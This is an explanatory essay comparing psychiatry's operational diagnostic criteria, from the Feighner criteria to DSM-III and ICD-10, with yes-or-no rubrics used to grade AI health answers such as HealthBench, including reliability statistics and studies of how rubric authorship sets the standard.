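# Lessons from psychiatry's diagnostic criteria for rubric grading of AI answers

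## Diagnostic criteria in psychiatry and grading rubrics for AI answers

Psychiatrists use operational criteria to decide whether to give a diagnosis. Each set of criteria is a written list of signs, with a rule for how many a patient must show. American psychiatrists developed these criteria during the 1970s and made them official in 1980, in the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III). A rubric for grading AI answers has much the same form. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, checks one answer against a list of items and marks each as met or not met. A formula then turns the marks into a score. Developers use rubrics where no answer key exists, as with medical advice.

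Diagnostic criteria and grading rubrics both break an experienced person's overall judgment into small decisions that different people should be able to make the same way. Psychiatrists have used this method for half a century and have had time to learn what they can conclude when clinicians using the same criteria agree. AI researchers adopted it only in the last few years.

### From loose descriptions to counted symptoms

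American psychiatrists in the 1950s often disagreed about diagnosis, and many were not very concerned about it. Psychoanalysts headed nearly every university department and generally held that conventional diagnosis could harm patients, as Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy (2010) recount in *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*. Studies from 1949 onwards found that two psychiatrists diagnosing the same patients agreed little more often than chance would predict. At a 1953 American Psychiatric Association conference on evaluating treatments, participants admitted that they could not judge whether treatments worked, because they had no standard criteria for diagnosis or outcome.

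In *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* (1989), Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, recalled the manual's second edition, published in 1968, as a set of general and often vague descriptions. Clinicians had to decide for themselves which features mattered and how many were enough for a diagnosis. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a study from about 1970 that examined why New York hospitals reported so much more schizophrenia than London ones. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed many of the New York patients with manic-depressive illness. Differing rules were one of several sources of disagreement, but the one that a written list could most directly address.

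The list came from Washington University in St. Louis, where the psychiatry department had never embraced psychoanalysis. In 1967 John Feighner, a junior resident, proposed a review of the best existing papers on diagnosis. Six psychiatrists met over roughly nine months in the office of Eli Robins, a senior member of the department, and turned the review into a new set of criteria, which they published in January 1972. The Feighner criteria covered 14 disorders by Kendler and colleagues' count and 15 by Spitzer's. For each disorder they specified the symptoms a patient had to have and, in many cases, symptoms that ruled the diagnosis out. The group also allowed patients who fit no disorder well to be labeled "undiagnosed". According to Surís and colleagues, Samuel Guze, one of the six, and his colleagues found that this label applied to as many as a third of their cases.

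The group discussed depression first. The main requirement for a definite diagnosis was low mood plus at least five of eight symptoms.

- poor appetite or weight loss
- trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much
- tiredness
- agitation or slowed movement
- loss of interest, including sexual interest
- self-reproach or guilt
- slow thinking or poor concentration
- thoughts of death or suicide

A patient with low mood who also has insomnia, tiredness, guilt and poor concentration has four of the eight symptoms, one short of the five required. If the patient has also lost weight, the clinician can make the diagnosis. No single symptom on the list is necessary. Guze later defended this form by arguing that psychiatric disorders rarely have one defining feature, and that patients with the same disorder tend to share many signs without all sharing any particular one.

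The items had rather casual origins. Feighner relied heavily on a 1957 paper by Cassidy and colleagues, which required six of ten symptoms. When asked years later how he had settled on six, Cassidy replied, "It sounded about right." The St. Louis group dropped constipation from his list because most constipated people are not depressed, and added guilt because too many of the symptoms were physical. Kendler and colleagues know of no study by the group that tested its cutoff of five. The group was open about this and called all its criteria tentative.

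Spitzer learned of the Feighner criteria through a large collaborative study of depression, whose organizers needed several research sites to diagnose patients in the same way. Between about 1972 and 1974 he made six visits to St. Louis, where he and the psychologist Jean Endicott worked with Robins on a revised and longer set, the Research Diagnostic Criteria. Robins kept asking what the evidence was for each disorder they proposed to add. The set appeared in 1975, and Spitzer reports that its reliability was considerably better than earlier studies had found for psychiatric diagnoses.

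Spitzer had two working precedents, and he persuaded the task force for DSM-III to use operational criteria throughout. One member dissented, arguing that such criteria should be used only in research. The manual, published in 1980, contained criteria for nearly all of its more than 200 disorders, and a convention among researchers became the ordinary way to diagnose. The list of depression symptoms has since changed only modestly. In DSM-5, published in 2013, low mood is itself one of nine symptoms, and the patient must have five of them within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest or pleasure.

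### HealthBench

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics used in AI research, sorts them by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one verdict, an analytic rubric yields a separate mark for each broad quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric reduces every item to a yes-or-no question. Atomic rubrics are the ones that resemble a psychiatrist's list of symptoms. The survey's examples include HealthBench, which tests how well AI models answer health questions.

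OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a user message that the model under test must answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 grading items, according to the news site TechRound, or about ten per conversation. Each item has a weight between −10 and +10, positive if it describes something a good answer should contain and negative if it describes a fault. OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader, according to the announcement quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

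The procedure is easiest to follow in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation of the test. The grader receives the full conversation, a single item and an instruction to return its verdict in a fixed format. It judges each item independently of the others, so one answer can take ten to twenty calls to the grader. A program then adds up the weights of all the items met, including any negative ones, and divides:

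score = points earned ÷ sum of the positive weights

Negative weights reduce the points earned but are not included in the divisor. An answer that meets every positive item and commits no listed fault therefore scores 1, and an answer that loses more points than it earns scores below 0. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1.

Inspect Evals also reports that 39% of the items concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as noticing that the user has left out something important. The rest concern communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%).

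### A rubric for a baby's fever

In an invented example of the arithmetic, a parent writes that their young baby has a fever and asks what to do. The grader checks the model's answer against a rubric of five items.

| Item | What the answer does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Says clearly that a baby under three months needs urgent care | +5 |
| B | Asks the baby's age | +5 |
| C | Explains how to take the temperature | +4 |
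| D | Advises on fluids | +4 |
| E | Recommends aspirin | −6 |

The positive weights sum to 18. An answer that meets A, B and C but omits fluids earns 14 points, for a score of 14/18, or 0.78. If it also recommended aspirin, which doctors warn against giving to children, it would lose 6 points and score 8/18, or 0.44.

The rubric author is the person or model that chose these items, worded them and set their weights. The overseer is the person or body whose view of good work the grade should represent. For the fever question, that might be a children's doctor or a national health service. The author and the overseer are often different. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers by June 2026, and that researchers at the company turn the physicians' feedback into rubrics.

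### HealthBench and its successors in late 2026

OpenAI still reported HealthBench scores in late 2026, though by then it preferred a newer test for its strongest models. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September. They are on a scale of 0 to 100 and are adjusted for answer length.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
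|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

HealthBench Hard is a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations. The Consensus version keeps only items about 34 important behaviors on which physicians strongly agreed, and models already score close to the maximum on it. HealthBench Professional is a separate test of questions that clinicians ask models. It is the only one of the four tests on which scores rose by more than ten points across these three models.

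OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, beyond which higher scores no longer indicate better answers. Scores are near 58 out of 100, so the company evidently does not expect better answers to earn most of the remaining points. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that benchmark predicted gains on OpenAI's held-out internal tests much better.

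The length adjustment compensates for longer answers having more chances to meet positive items, whether or not the extra text helps the reader. OpenAI estimated the size of this effect by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness, according to its report on its August models, *GPT-5.6* (2026). On HealthBench, an answer now loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses about 6 points. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

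Physicians do not score especially well on these tests. On the original HealthBench, physicians writing without AI scored 0.13, a figure that Inspect Evals takes from OpenAI's paper. Those who could consult OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. On HealthBench Professional, physicians' answers scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 working inside a product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. It is unclear from the scores whether the physicians gave worse advice or merely met fewer rubric items.

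Two further tests apply the method to mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a subset of 610 HealthBench conversations, which clinicians reviewed for relevance without knowing which were controls. Three AI graders from different companies ranked 20 models on it in nearly the same order, and the leading models were statistically tied. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts and released in September 2026. By October, the company's safety reports, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), used it alongside HealthBench.

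Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. In mathematics or coding, a program can compute the reward by checking the result. Open-ended questions have no such check, and Chen and colleagues describe how researchers have used rubric scores instead, a method called rubric-based reinforcement learning.

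### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent gradings give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a result reflects what people want to measure. According to Surís and colleagues, the reliability of a diagnosis concerns whether different clinicians arrive at the same one, and its validity concerns whether the syndrome is coherent and is what clinicians take it to be. Grading can be reliable without being valid. If two graders both give the fever answer 0.78, and do so again next month, their grading is reliable, but the answer may still have given the parent poor advice.

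Evidence of validity, called a validator, has to come from outside the list. Robins and Guze set out the main kinds for psychiatry in 1970. Besides a careful clinical description and a clear boundary with other disorders, they wanted laboratory findings, studies of patients' families and follow-up over the years. One early study followed patients who had met criteria for what was then called hysteria and found that 90% of them still had the same diagnosis six to eight years later. A validator for the fever rubric might be whether parents who read high-scoring answers got their babies to a doctor in time.

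Reliability is easier to put a number on, but the obvious number, the percentage of verdicts on which two graders agree, is too generous. Two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of verdicts on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an item as met. Suppose two graders apply the fever rubric to many answers, agree on 90% of the verdicts, and each mark half the items as met. By chance, both would mark "met" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and "not met" on another 0.25, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

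Researchers who check an AI grader against physicians often report macro F1 instead. The F1 score for "met" verdicts combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of truly met items that it found. It equals twice the number of correct "met" verdicts, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of wrong verdicts. F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two.

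Averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" reveals errors that raw agreement can hide. Suppose physicians mark 80 of 100 items as met and 20 as not met. The grader agrees with them on 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so it makes 14 mistakes. Its F1 is 152/(152 + 14) = 0.92 for "met" and 20/(20 + 14) = 0.59 for "not met", and the average, macro F1, is 0.75. Raw agreement is 86%, even though the grader missed half of the failures. HealthBench includes a check of this kind, with more than 60,000 examples that physicians have already judged.

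### How far the two practices correspond

Grading rubrics closely match diagnostic criteria in form. The AI answer corresponds to the patient, each rubric item to a symptom, and the grader to the clinician. The rule of five out of eight corresponds to an aggregation rule, a formula for turning item verdicts into a score or a pass. Items with negative weights roughly correspond to symptoms that rule out a diagnosis, although recommending aspirin only lowers an answer's score by 6 points, whereas an excluding symptom rules out the diagnosis regardless of the other symptoms.

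Three differences limit what one field can learn from the other. The first is how often each field reuses its items. Psychiatrists apply the same few items to every patient who might be depressed, so evidence about each item accumulates. By July 2009, other publications had cited the Feighner paper on diagnostic criteria 4,731 times. A rubric author often writes items for a single task, and an item about taking a baby's temperature is of no use in grading a conversation about insulin. Some items do recur, such as those for the 34 behaviors in HealthBench Consensus, but most of HealthBench's 48,562 items have no comparable history of use and correction.

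Rubric authors have an advantage too, because they can ask the overseer what it prefers. A health service can read two replies to the worried parent and say which it would rather have sent, even if it is mistaken about what helps parents. Researchers can then compare that preference with the scores. Psychiatrists have nobody who can tell them whether a patient really has depression, so they have to infer it from the course of the illness, the family history and the other validators.

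A developer who uses a rubric as a reward adjusts a model over thousands of rounds to raise its score, so the rubric's items have already shaped the answers that the grader will check against them. Psychiatric patients, by contrast, did not develop their symptoms to satisfy the Feighner criteria, and although some may learn what to report, no clinician repeatedly adjusts a patient to meet more of the criteria.

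## The disagreement that shared written criteria remove

A written list of criteria can settle a disagreement between two judges only when they disagree because they use different rules. Spitzer, Endicott and Robins argued in 1975 that such differences were the largest source of unreliable diagnosis in psychiatry, and they urged the American Psychiatric Association to put explicit criteria into DSM-III. The value of a shared list therefore depends on how much of the disagreement comes from differing rules.

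### Five sources of disagreement

The 1975 scheme divides disagreement into five sources, which Sholomskas (1990) defines with clinical examples in *Interviewing Methods*. Each has a counterpart in grading the answer to the parent of a feverish baby.

| Source | Two clinicians disagree because | Two graders disagree because |
|---|---|---|
| Subject variance | the patient presents differently to each of them | the model wrote two different answers to the same question, and each grader read one |
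| Occasion variance | the disorder changed between the interviews | the developer updated the model between the gradings |
| Information variance | one asks the family and the other asks only the patient | one saw an earlier message giving the baby's age and the other saw only the answer |
| Observer variance | one attends to agitation and the other to suicidal thoughts | one overlooked half a sentence about fluids |
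| Criterion variance | one follows DSM-III, which ruled out panic disorder in a patient with agoraphobia, and the other follows its 1987 revision, which allowed both | one requires the answer to ask the baby's age and the other does not |

Sending every grader the same saved answer removes subject and occasion variance from the comparison. HealthBench also gives its grader the whole conversation, so two graders working that way have the same information, and only observer and criterion variance remain. Anyone judging the model still needs to grade many of its answers, because they vary. Psychiatrists seldom have this advantage, because by the second interview the patient may have slept, remembered something or grown tired of the questions.

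### Swapping the rules

Criterion variance and observer variance both lead two graders to reach different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose the graders swap rules, but each keeps their own reading of the answer. If their verdicts swap too, the disagreement came from the rules (criterion variance), and if each grader's verdict stays the same, it came from their readings (observer variance).

Two invented graders, Ana and Ben, use different criteria. Ana passes any answer that tells the parent to get urgent care, while Ben also requires the answer to ask the baby's age. They also interpret wording differently. Ana counts "have someone look at her today" as advice to get urgent care, but Ben thinks it is too mild.

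| The answer | Own rules | Rules swapped | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "go to the emergency department now" and does not ask the age | Ana passes it, Ben fails it | Ana fails it, Ben passes it | Rules |
| Says "have someone look at her today" and asks the age | Ana passes it, Ben fails it | Ana passes it, Ben fails it | Readings |
| Says "have someone look at her today" and does not ask the age | Ana passes it, Ben fails it | Both fail it | Rules and readings together |

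A shared rule, whether Ana's or Ben's, ends the graders' disagreement about the emergency department, but not their disagreement about the answer that says "today" and asks the age. If the answer says "today" and omits the age, they still disagree under Ana's rule. Under Ben's rule they both fail it, and their agreement hides that they read the advice differently.

The test assumes that a rule and a reading can be separated, but an item's wording can make that difficult. Ana and Ben disagree about "today" partly because each has their own definition of "urgent". If the rubric author rewrote the item to require care within the hour, those definitions would no longer matter. More exact wording can therefore turn some observer variance into criterion variance, which the shared list then removes.

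### What psychiatrists blamed in 1962

In 1962, Ward and colleagues tried to count how many diagnostic disagreements each cause explained. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes their procedure. An experienced psychiatrist interviewed a patient, and after the patient had rested for a few minutes, a second psychiatrist conducted another interview. The two then compared diagnoses and worked out the reasons for any differences. Ward and colleagues attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to inadequacies of the nomenclature (the official set of diagnoses and their descriptions), 32.5% to inconstancy in the clinician and 5% to inconstancy in the patient.

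If those percentages are exact, the number of disagreements was 40 or a multiple of 40. If it was 40, the counts were 25, 13 and 2, and with a sample that small, the nomenclature's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a half to three-quarters.

The discussions show that the psychiatrists could often agree about what they had seen and still have no agreed way to name it. The swap test would attribute this pattern to rules, and the pattern gave reformers a good reason to start with the manual. But the discussions cannot show how many of the 25 disagreements a better manual would have prevented, because nobody diagnosed the same patients again with one. Both psychiatrists also knew each other's verdicts by then, and a professional may find it easier to blame the manual than to admit having missed something. The tally gives each disagreement a single cause, although rules and readings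 can produce one jointly. "Inadequate nomenclature" is also broader than criterion variance, because a manual that forces a choice between two categories when the patient fits neither is inadequate even if both psychiatrists follow it identically.

The patient's 5% is partly a result of the timetable. A few minutes' rest leaves little time for a disorder to change.

In a companion study of 153 patients, *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), the same team of Beck, Ward and colleagues found that pairs of psychiatrists agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, and in 81% of those where both felt certain. When each could give an alternative as well as a preferred diagnosis, the pair had at least one diagnosis in common in 82% of cases. The psychiatrists had often considered the same possibilities and ranked them differently, which fits Ward's emphasis on the labels. They also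 rated the depth of depression on a four-point scale, and the pairs came within one point of each other 99% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because two people choosing at random would do so 62.5% of the time, in 10 of the 16 possible combinations.

### Agreement before and after explicit criteria

Other studies from before 1980 found similar levels of agreement. In one, described in Aboraya and colleagues' review, ten experienced psychiatrists diagnosed 91 cases, and a second opinion matched the first 57% of the time. In another, pairs of psychiatrists examined 426 state hospital patients and agreed on the specific subtype for only half of them. In a third, two psychiatrists saw each of 90 outpatients about three days apart and agreed 63% of the time.

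In 1974 Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss recalculated the results of six earlier studies as kappas. The kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52, according to Kirk and Kutchins's critical 1994 article *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*. Spitzer and Fleiss judged reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism.

Results with explicit criteria looked much better. The abstract of *Research diagnostic criteria* (1978), by Spitzer, Endicott and Robins, describes reliability as high. They ran three studies of hospital inpatients, and the psychiatry blog 1boringoldman quotes the paper's description of the designs. In two, one rater interviewed the patient while the other watched, and each then made a diagnosis. In the other, two raters interviewed the patient separately at different times.

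In a joint interview, a second rater watches and hears exactly what the interviewer hears, so neither information variance nor change in the patient can cause their ratings to differ. The effect is visible in results Sholomskas reports for the Schedule for Affective Disorders and Schizophrenia, the interview schedule that accompanied the new criteria. The results are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between patients, with 1 as the maximum. They ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for joint interviews with 150 inpatients, and from 0.49 to 0.93 for 60 inpatients interviewed again two days to a week later.

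DSM-III's own field trials came next. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares the kappas from those trials with kappas from earlier work, including a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues. The overall figure for Spitzer and Fleiss is the mean that Kirk and Kutchins give.

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III field trials, 1980 |
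|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Affective disorders | 0.41 | 0.82 for mania, 0.55 for depression | 0.83 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Overall | 0.52 | | 0.72 |

The usual argument for the reform is the rise from 0.52 to 0.72. The middle column complicates that argument, because studies from that period that combined diagnostic criteria with structured interviews had mixed results. Helzer and colleagues' kappa was far above the older figure for anxiety but almost identical to the older figure for schizophrenia.

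### Whether the criteria caused the gain

Structured interviews arrived together with the criteria. Unlike the criteria, they reduce information variance, because every clinician asks the same questions in much the same order. Surís and colleagues point out that researchers could not measure the reliability of the criteria until structured interviews were available. The high reliability figures therefore reflect both the criteria and the interviews.

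Some evidence suggests that the interview mattered a great deal. Sholomskas cites a 1987 comparison between the diagnoses in 220 inpatients' charts and those from another structured interview, the Diagnostic Interview Schedule. Kappas ranged from −0.03 to 0.39, although DSM-III had been the official manual for seven years. Hospital staff and researchers could refer to the same written criteria, but they had gathered their information in very different ways.

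Separating the effect of the new criteria from that of structured interviews would have needed four groups of clinicians. Two would use the old descriptions and two the new criteria, and within each pair one group would follow a structured interview while the other chose its own questions. Nobody seems to have run this test. Kirk and Kutchins note that no study of DSM-III even compared it directly with an earlier edition.

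Critics also dispute the size of the gain. In the field trials, clinicians who responded to a nationwide appeal each teamed up with a colleague to diagnose several patients. The developers calculated kappa for broad classes of disorder, so a pair counted as agreeing perfectly even if one clinician diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one. Among 13 kappas for children in one part of the trials, six were a perfect 1.0, and three of those six were each based on a single patient. A separate exercise with written case summaries gave lower figures than the live interviews. These lower figures are a problem for the reformers, because a written summary removes every difference in information and should make agreement easier. The trials also had a persuasive purpose. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes their main focus as demonstrating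 that explicit criteria could improve reliability.

Kirk and Kutchins rely most on a 1992 study of the manual's revised edition, which several of the manual's main developers helped to run. Experienced clinicians received repeated training, practiced on recorded interviews and used a structured interview built around the criteria. Pairs of them interviewed 592 people. The average kappa was 0.61 among the 390 patients and 0.37 among the 202 people from outside psychiatric care. After two decades of work, the figure for patients was only slightly higher than the 1974 mean of 0.52. But the two averages cover different disorders and patients, and the 1992 study used separate interviews, which are a harder test than joint ones. Its results cast doubt on the claim that DSM-III had solved the problem, but they do not establish that criteria achieved nothing.

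The gain is even harder to find in routine practice. Danish psychiatrists moved from ICD-8, an edition of the World Health Organization's classification that described typical cases, to the operational criteria of ICD-10. *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* (Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2016) compares about 51,000 patients from 1980 to 1985 with about 52,000 from 2001 to 2010 at five psychiatric departments in Copenhagen. Each department served its own district, and the districts were socially similar, so the researchers expected shared criteria to bring the departments' diagnoses closer together.

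The differences between departments did not shrink overall. Depending on the department, 10% to 19% of patients left with a diagnosis of schizophrenia under ICD-8, and 19% to 28% under ICD-10. The gap between the highest and lowest departments grew from about 8 percentage points to more than 15 for affective disorders, and narrowed from 5.5 points to about 3 for personality disorders. Local history explained at least one outlier. In the ICD-10 years, one department still diagnosed schizotypal disorder about three times as often as any other. The people who ran it had been trained by a senior psychiatrist who had introduced the concept of schizotypy in another department.

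The study compares departments' totals, so it is weak evidence about individual disagreement. Two departments can report the same share of schizophrenia while disagreeing about every patient, or different shares only because their patients differ. Hospitals also lost more than half their psychiatric beds between the two periods, and Nordgaard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for many such influences. Still, if written criteria had standardized everyday diagnosis, we would expect some sign of it in 100,000 discharges.

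One explanation is that clinicians with a shared manual do not necessarily follow it. Boberg and colleagues gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries that use ICD-10. Doctors given the same case read the same information and chose from the same list of 30 diagnoses, and two of them agreed about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.48 and was not significantly higher among more experienced doctors. On a case of bipolar disorder, 94% chose the intended diagnosis. On one case of schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, even though an ICD-10 rule gives schizophrenia precedence.

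The researchers had not told the doctors to apply the criteria systematically, so the study measures ordinary judgment more than use of the criteria. The doctors had the same written criteria, but many evidently judged by different ones. This criterion variance can persist as long as clinicians don't consult the manual. An AI grader has less opportunity to drift because a program shows it the rubric item for every verdict. Aboraya and colleagues report that some clinicians choose the diagnosis that an insurer will reimburse, an incentive that an AI grader doesn't have.

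### Yes-or-no questions in place of rating scales

In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), researchers at Google compared two ways of rating AI health answers. The move from one to the other resembles psychiatry's change from descriptions to criteria. The team began with Likert scales, on which a rater picks a point between, for example, "very poor" and "very good". They then broke these broad questions into many narrow yes-or-no questions, which they call Precise Boolean rubrics. For the fever answer, a rater might check whether it explains how to take a temperature and whether it mentions fluids, rather than rate how complete the advice is.

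Medical experts and non-experts used both formats to rate answers to questions about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, obesity and heart disease. The questions came with data such as readings from wearable devices. Raters agreed with each other significantly more when they used the Boolean rubrics, as measured by intraclass correlation.

The full Boolean set was too long for people to complete at reasonable cost, so the team produced an adaptive version in which Google's Gemini model classifies each rubric item as relevant or not to a given question and answer. Gemini's classifications matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Despite the errors, the shortened rubrics kept the improvement in agreement. Raters took about half as long with the adaptive version as with the Likert scales, a saving the full set did not provide.

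The team also checked whether scores fell when answers were known to be worse. For each of 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model answered health questions twice, once with the person's full data and once with the key measurements removed and an instruction not to use personal data. An automated grader using the Boolean rubrics consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without the key measurements. With the Likert scales, the drop was smaller and inconsistent.

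### The effect of a coarser scale

The Google study has a confound much like the one in psychiatry. The new rubrics made the criteria more explicit, but they also replaced a multi-point scale with a two-point scale and increased the number of questions. Either of the last two changes can raise an agreement figure without making the graders' rules more alike.

*Handle with CARE* (2026) shows how the scale alone affects agreement. Three annotators rated the tone of texts on four levels, and each pair chose the same level for 85% to 89% of the texts. When the researchers merged these same ratings into acceptable and unacceptable, agreement rose to about 95%. Correcting for chance does not reliably remove this effect. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a small study, kappa between a human and a model annotator rose from 0.42 to 0.76 when the researchers collapsed a five-level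 rubric to two levels. For two humans, the two-level kappa was 0.68, and the paper gives the five-level figure as both 0.45 and 0.54. Fewer points are not consistently better or worse. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that models matched human ratings best on the one from 0 to 5.

The number of questions matters because graders' random errors tend to cancel when a program averages over many verdicts. If one question has reliability ρ, the average of k equally good questions has reliability

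R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

provided that all the questions measure the same thing and that the errors are independent. A single question with a reliability of 0.30 is poor. The average of ten such questions reaches 3.0/3.7, or 0.81, though no individual verdict has become any more trustworthy.

*RubricsTree* (2026), which tests AI agents that give personal health advice, compared automated grading with the judgments of six experts on both whole answers and individual criteria. For whole answers, a holistic method already used in industry had an intraclass correlation of 0.29 with the experts' scores, and yes-or-no rubrics raised it to 0.88. Averaging could account for part of that increase, but not for the rise in kappa from 0.43 to 0.79, because the researchers calculated kappa on individual criteria. The coarser yes-or-no scale might still explain some of the rise in kappa.

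In the Google study, the test with the missing measurements is evidence against an effect of scale alone. Merging several points into two discards information, so a coarser scale alone should have made the scores less sensitive to a drop in quality, but they became more sensitive. Some of that sensitivity may come from the items, if they asked directly whether the answer used the person's data, which the researchers had removed. To separate the causes, a study would need two more groups of raters, one answering the broad questions with yes or no and one rating the narrow questions on a Likert scale. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long clinical answers, used an easier partial remedy. Before comparing broad and narrow formats, it reduced the five-point ratings to three points and combined the sentence-by-sentence ratings into one judgment per passage.

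*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) tests criterion variance more directly by varying how much of a rubric AI graders share. When each model wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at only about 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving them the same names for the dimensions of quality, and nothing else, raised the correlation by 0.32 for one model and 0.45 for another, to an average of about 0.62. The paper calls such agreement a "shared illusion" because the shared rubric produces it. That is a fair warning about validity, but removing criterion variance means producing agreement in this way. The experiment shows the effect more cleanly than anything in the psychiatric record, where criteria, interviews and training all changed at once.

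Graders can still disagree substantially when they share every item. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that two models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, applied the same 931 items to the work of three AI research systems and agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. Since both had the same written rules, nearly all of the remaining disagreement must come from how they read the items and the reports. Kappa was highest, at 0.65, for the clearly weakest system, where both graders found the same things missing. It was 0.40 for the top-ranked system and 0.31 on that system's most important items.

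## How the choice of criteria sets the standard

Sharing a list of criteria removes criterion variance among the people who use it, but their diagnoses still depend on who wrote the list. In 1982 Jean Endicott and colleagues compared several sets of criteria for schizophrenia. Clinicians could apply the sets about equally reliably, but the broadest set gave the diagnosis about seven times as often as the narrowest. Two hospitals using different sets could each find that their own psychiatrists agreed, and still disagree with each other about most of the patients whom either hospital called schizophrenic.

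### One group of patients, five totals

Psychiatrists can measure those differences by applying several definitions to the same patients. Brockington's *Schizophrenia* (1992), an editorial that argues for abandoning the concept, gives the results for 250 consecutive admissions in Britain.

| Source of the diagnosis | Patients with schizophrenia |
|---|---|
| Hospital psychiatrists | 85 |
| Research team using the international classification | 65 |
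| Catego, a computer program | 55 |
| Research Diagnostic Criteria | 28 |
| DSM-III | 19 |

The computer program Catego relied largely on a short list of symptoms, such as hearing voices. The Research Diagnostic Criteria required similar symptoms but excluded patients with a manic or depressive syndrome. DSM-III also required evidence of a long illness and social decline. Brockington called such definitions a "tower of Babel of precise but conflicting criteria". Catego always returned the same diagnosis for the same data, so its consistency could not be improved, yet it found almost three times as many cases as DSM-III.

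The totals alone do not show whether the definitions picked out the same people. *A comparison of nine systems to diagnose schizophrenia* (1982) reports kappas between pairs of systems, based on the files of 283 hospital patients. The kappas were low except among the Feighner criteria and the two systems derived from them, the Research Diagnostic Criteria and DSM-III.

The choice of criteria also affected how well a diagnosis predicted a patient's outcome. Only six of the nine systems significantly predicted how patients were doing at long-term follow-up. Among the operational systems, DSM-III had the highest correlation with later outcome. Clinicians could not have learned about these differences from reliability figures.

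### Planted faults in security reports

Rubric authors can differ just as much. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Asgari, Ying and colleagues kept the AI outputs fixed and varied the rubric, the grader and the item format. Their main test used 12 fictional cloud-computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and the storage account kept no log of who had read them.

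The researchers prepared six reports on each system. Two were correct, and the other four each had one fault: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem attributed to the wrong part of the system, or an exaggerated account of what an attacker could do. In total, there were 24 correct and 48 faulty reports, all with known verdicts.

A researcher wrote six items for each system. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another 12 from the inventory alone. A report passed only if it met every item. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed when another Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, graded them.

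| Format | Hand-written items | Model-written items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| The same items as one paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each item scored from 1 to 5, with 4 needed | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both rubrics caught every faulty report. But the hand-written questions passed 96% to 100% of correct reports and the model-written ones passed 0% to 4%, whether the grader was Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5.

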